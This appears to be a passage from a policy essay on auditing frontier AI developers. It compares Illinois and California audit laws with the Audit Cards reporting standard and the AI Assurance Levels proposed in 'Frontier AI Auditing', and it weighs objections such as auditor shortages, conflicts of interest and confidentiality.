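If the evaluation log didn't record when marking ended, the auditor could look for the email that delivered the score or the time the server saved the file. If neither existed, the auditor should report that they could not confirm the claim. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe material gaps in their evidence, but the Illinois law only requires them to describe the information they reviewed, so an Illinois auditor could leave readers to work out what was missing.

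The auditor should also avoid relying on a single log that the company could have edited. The computing system's records would show when the tests ran, and the calendar entry for the approval meeting would help date the sign-off. To confirm that the tested and released models are the same, the auditor could watch an engineer calculate a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any part of the model does) for each one.

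Checking dates is quick, so the auditor can do it for every release instead of sampling and possibly missing a late test. Reading transcripts takes much longer, so the auditor would probably have to sample those.

### Audit Cards: reporting how the audit was done

Readers of an audit report also need to know about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts that should accompany any evaluation or audit, drawn from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with ten experts. In an Audit Card, auditors report on six features of the work, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations.

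Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on each feature, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The table compares their averages with what Illinois will require:

| Feature | Average score out of 2 | Illinois requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are, with their expertise and background | 0.75 | A list of the people involved, but not their qualifications |
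| What they examined, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 | Compliance with one section of the law; no conditions for obsolescence |
| How they examined it | 1.15 | The methodology |
| What access, time, computing power and money they had | 0.35 | The nature of the information they reviewed |
| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 | Conflicts of interest, but not the selection process or the fee |
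| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected | 1.10 | None |

The reports scored worst on access and payment. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Readers most need these facts to judge whether the company influenced the result. An auditor in Illinois could fill most of the gaps in the right-hand column with a page of text, and nothing in the law prevents this.

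The scores are limited evidence about audits. The 20 reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and many are developers' own papers about their models. Some evaluators now disclose more, as METR did when it reported its free computing credits from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues also graded only how thoroughly the reports described the work, so a report that stated and justified having no outside review could earn full marks for that feature.

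### Levels of assurance

Two auditors could both write that a company "substantially complied" after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in such a conclusion. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommendation |
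|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Works at the peak of current practice, but relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about particular systems | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
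| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

In the invented example, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the evaluation log, compare its dates with the launch announcement, and easily miss the preview customers. At AAL-2, the auditor might get the access log and interview the graders. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had forged all these records, which nobody yet knows how to do for a frontier developer.

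The Illinois law does not specify an assurance level. The access it gives auditors and the assessment of internal controls it requires resemble AAL-2, but a company could try to limit the auditor to documents. Auditors could resolve some of this uncertainty by stating which level they reached and which assumptions they had to make.

Brundage and his co-authors also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, a new review after each major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the systems that change fastest. Illinois requires only an annual audit, and an annual report can be badly out of date because developers now release new models within weeks of each other.

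The paper has 48 authors, and some work for organisations that test AI models or other products and could gain business if audits became compulsory. Two of the 48, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, also helped write *Audit Cards*, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors. An audit firm may know little about eliciting a model's abilities, while a small testing group may know little about internal controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists growing the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. It suggests that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, which the Illinois rule on competence allows. Demand should also be limited at first, because few companies are large enough for the law to cover. But strict independence rules will make any shortage worse. Many of the people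 who understand a company's tests have recently worked there, and a 12-month ban like California's would keep them from auditing their own former work.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids paying for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this pressure, Brundage and his co-authors recommend disclosing financial relationships and using standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois could start modestly by requiring each company to publish the audit fee and explain any change of auditor.

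Companies also worry about letting auditors see secrets such as model weights, unreleased products or methods for getting past safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Illinois allows similar restrictions, but a ban on notes and copies could leave an auditor unable to defend a finding that the company disputes. The company could instead keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor read, with an index that both sides sign. A court could open the copy if necessary.

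Business groups argue that auditing is premature without settled technical standards. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce witness opposing an earlier draft of AB 1405 told legislators that a registry of auditors would "breed distrust" because nobody had objective standards for judging their work. A supporter at the same hearing compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which he said businesses could not work without. The comparison is only partly convincing, because financial auditors have detailed rules to apply. Brundage and his co-authors accept that AI auditors need something similar. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation.

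The lack of standards matters much less for some questions than for others. An auditor can compare two dates without standards, but without them two competent auditors might disagree about whether the biology test was hard enough.

The most serious objection is that an auditor may approve weak rules because the company followed them faithfully. A company whose framework promises only "appropriate evaluations" could get a clean report every year, and the public might take that as proof that its models are safe. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have partly addressed this with an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded minimum compliance, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law has no such standard.

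*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors measure companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies, and choose their own criteria where necessary. Illinois does not require this, but an auditor there could still show that a framework is weak by counting the commitments specific enough to check. For example, if a framework contained 40 commitments and only 12 specified a test, a deadline or a responsible person, the auditor could report that the company had kept all 12 and that the other 28 were too vague to check.
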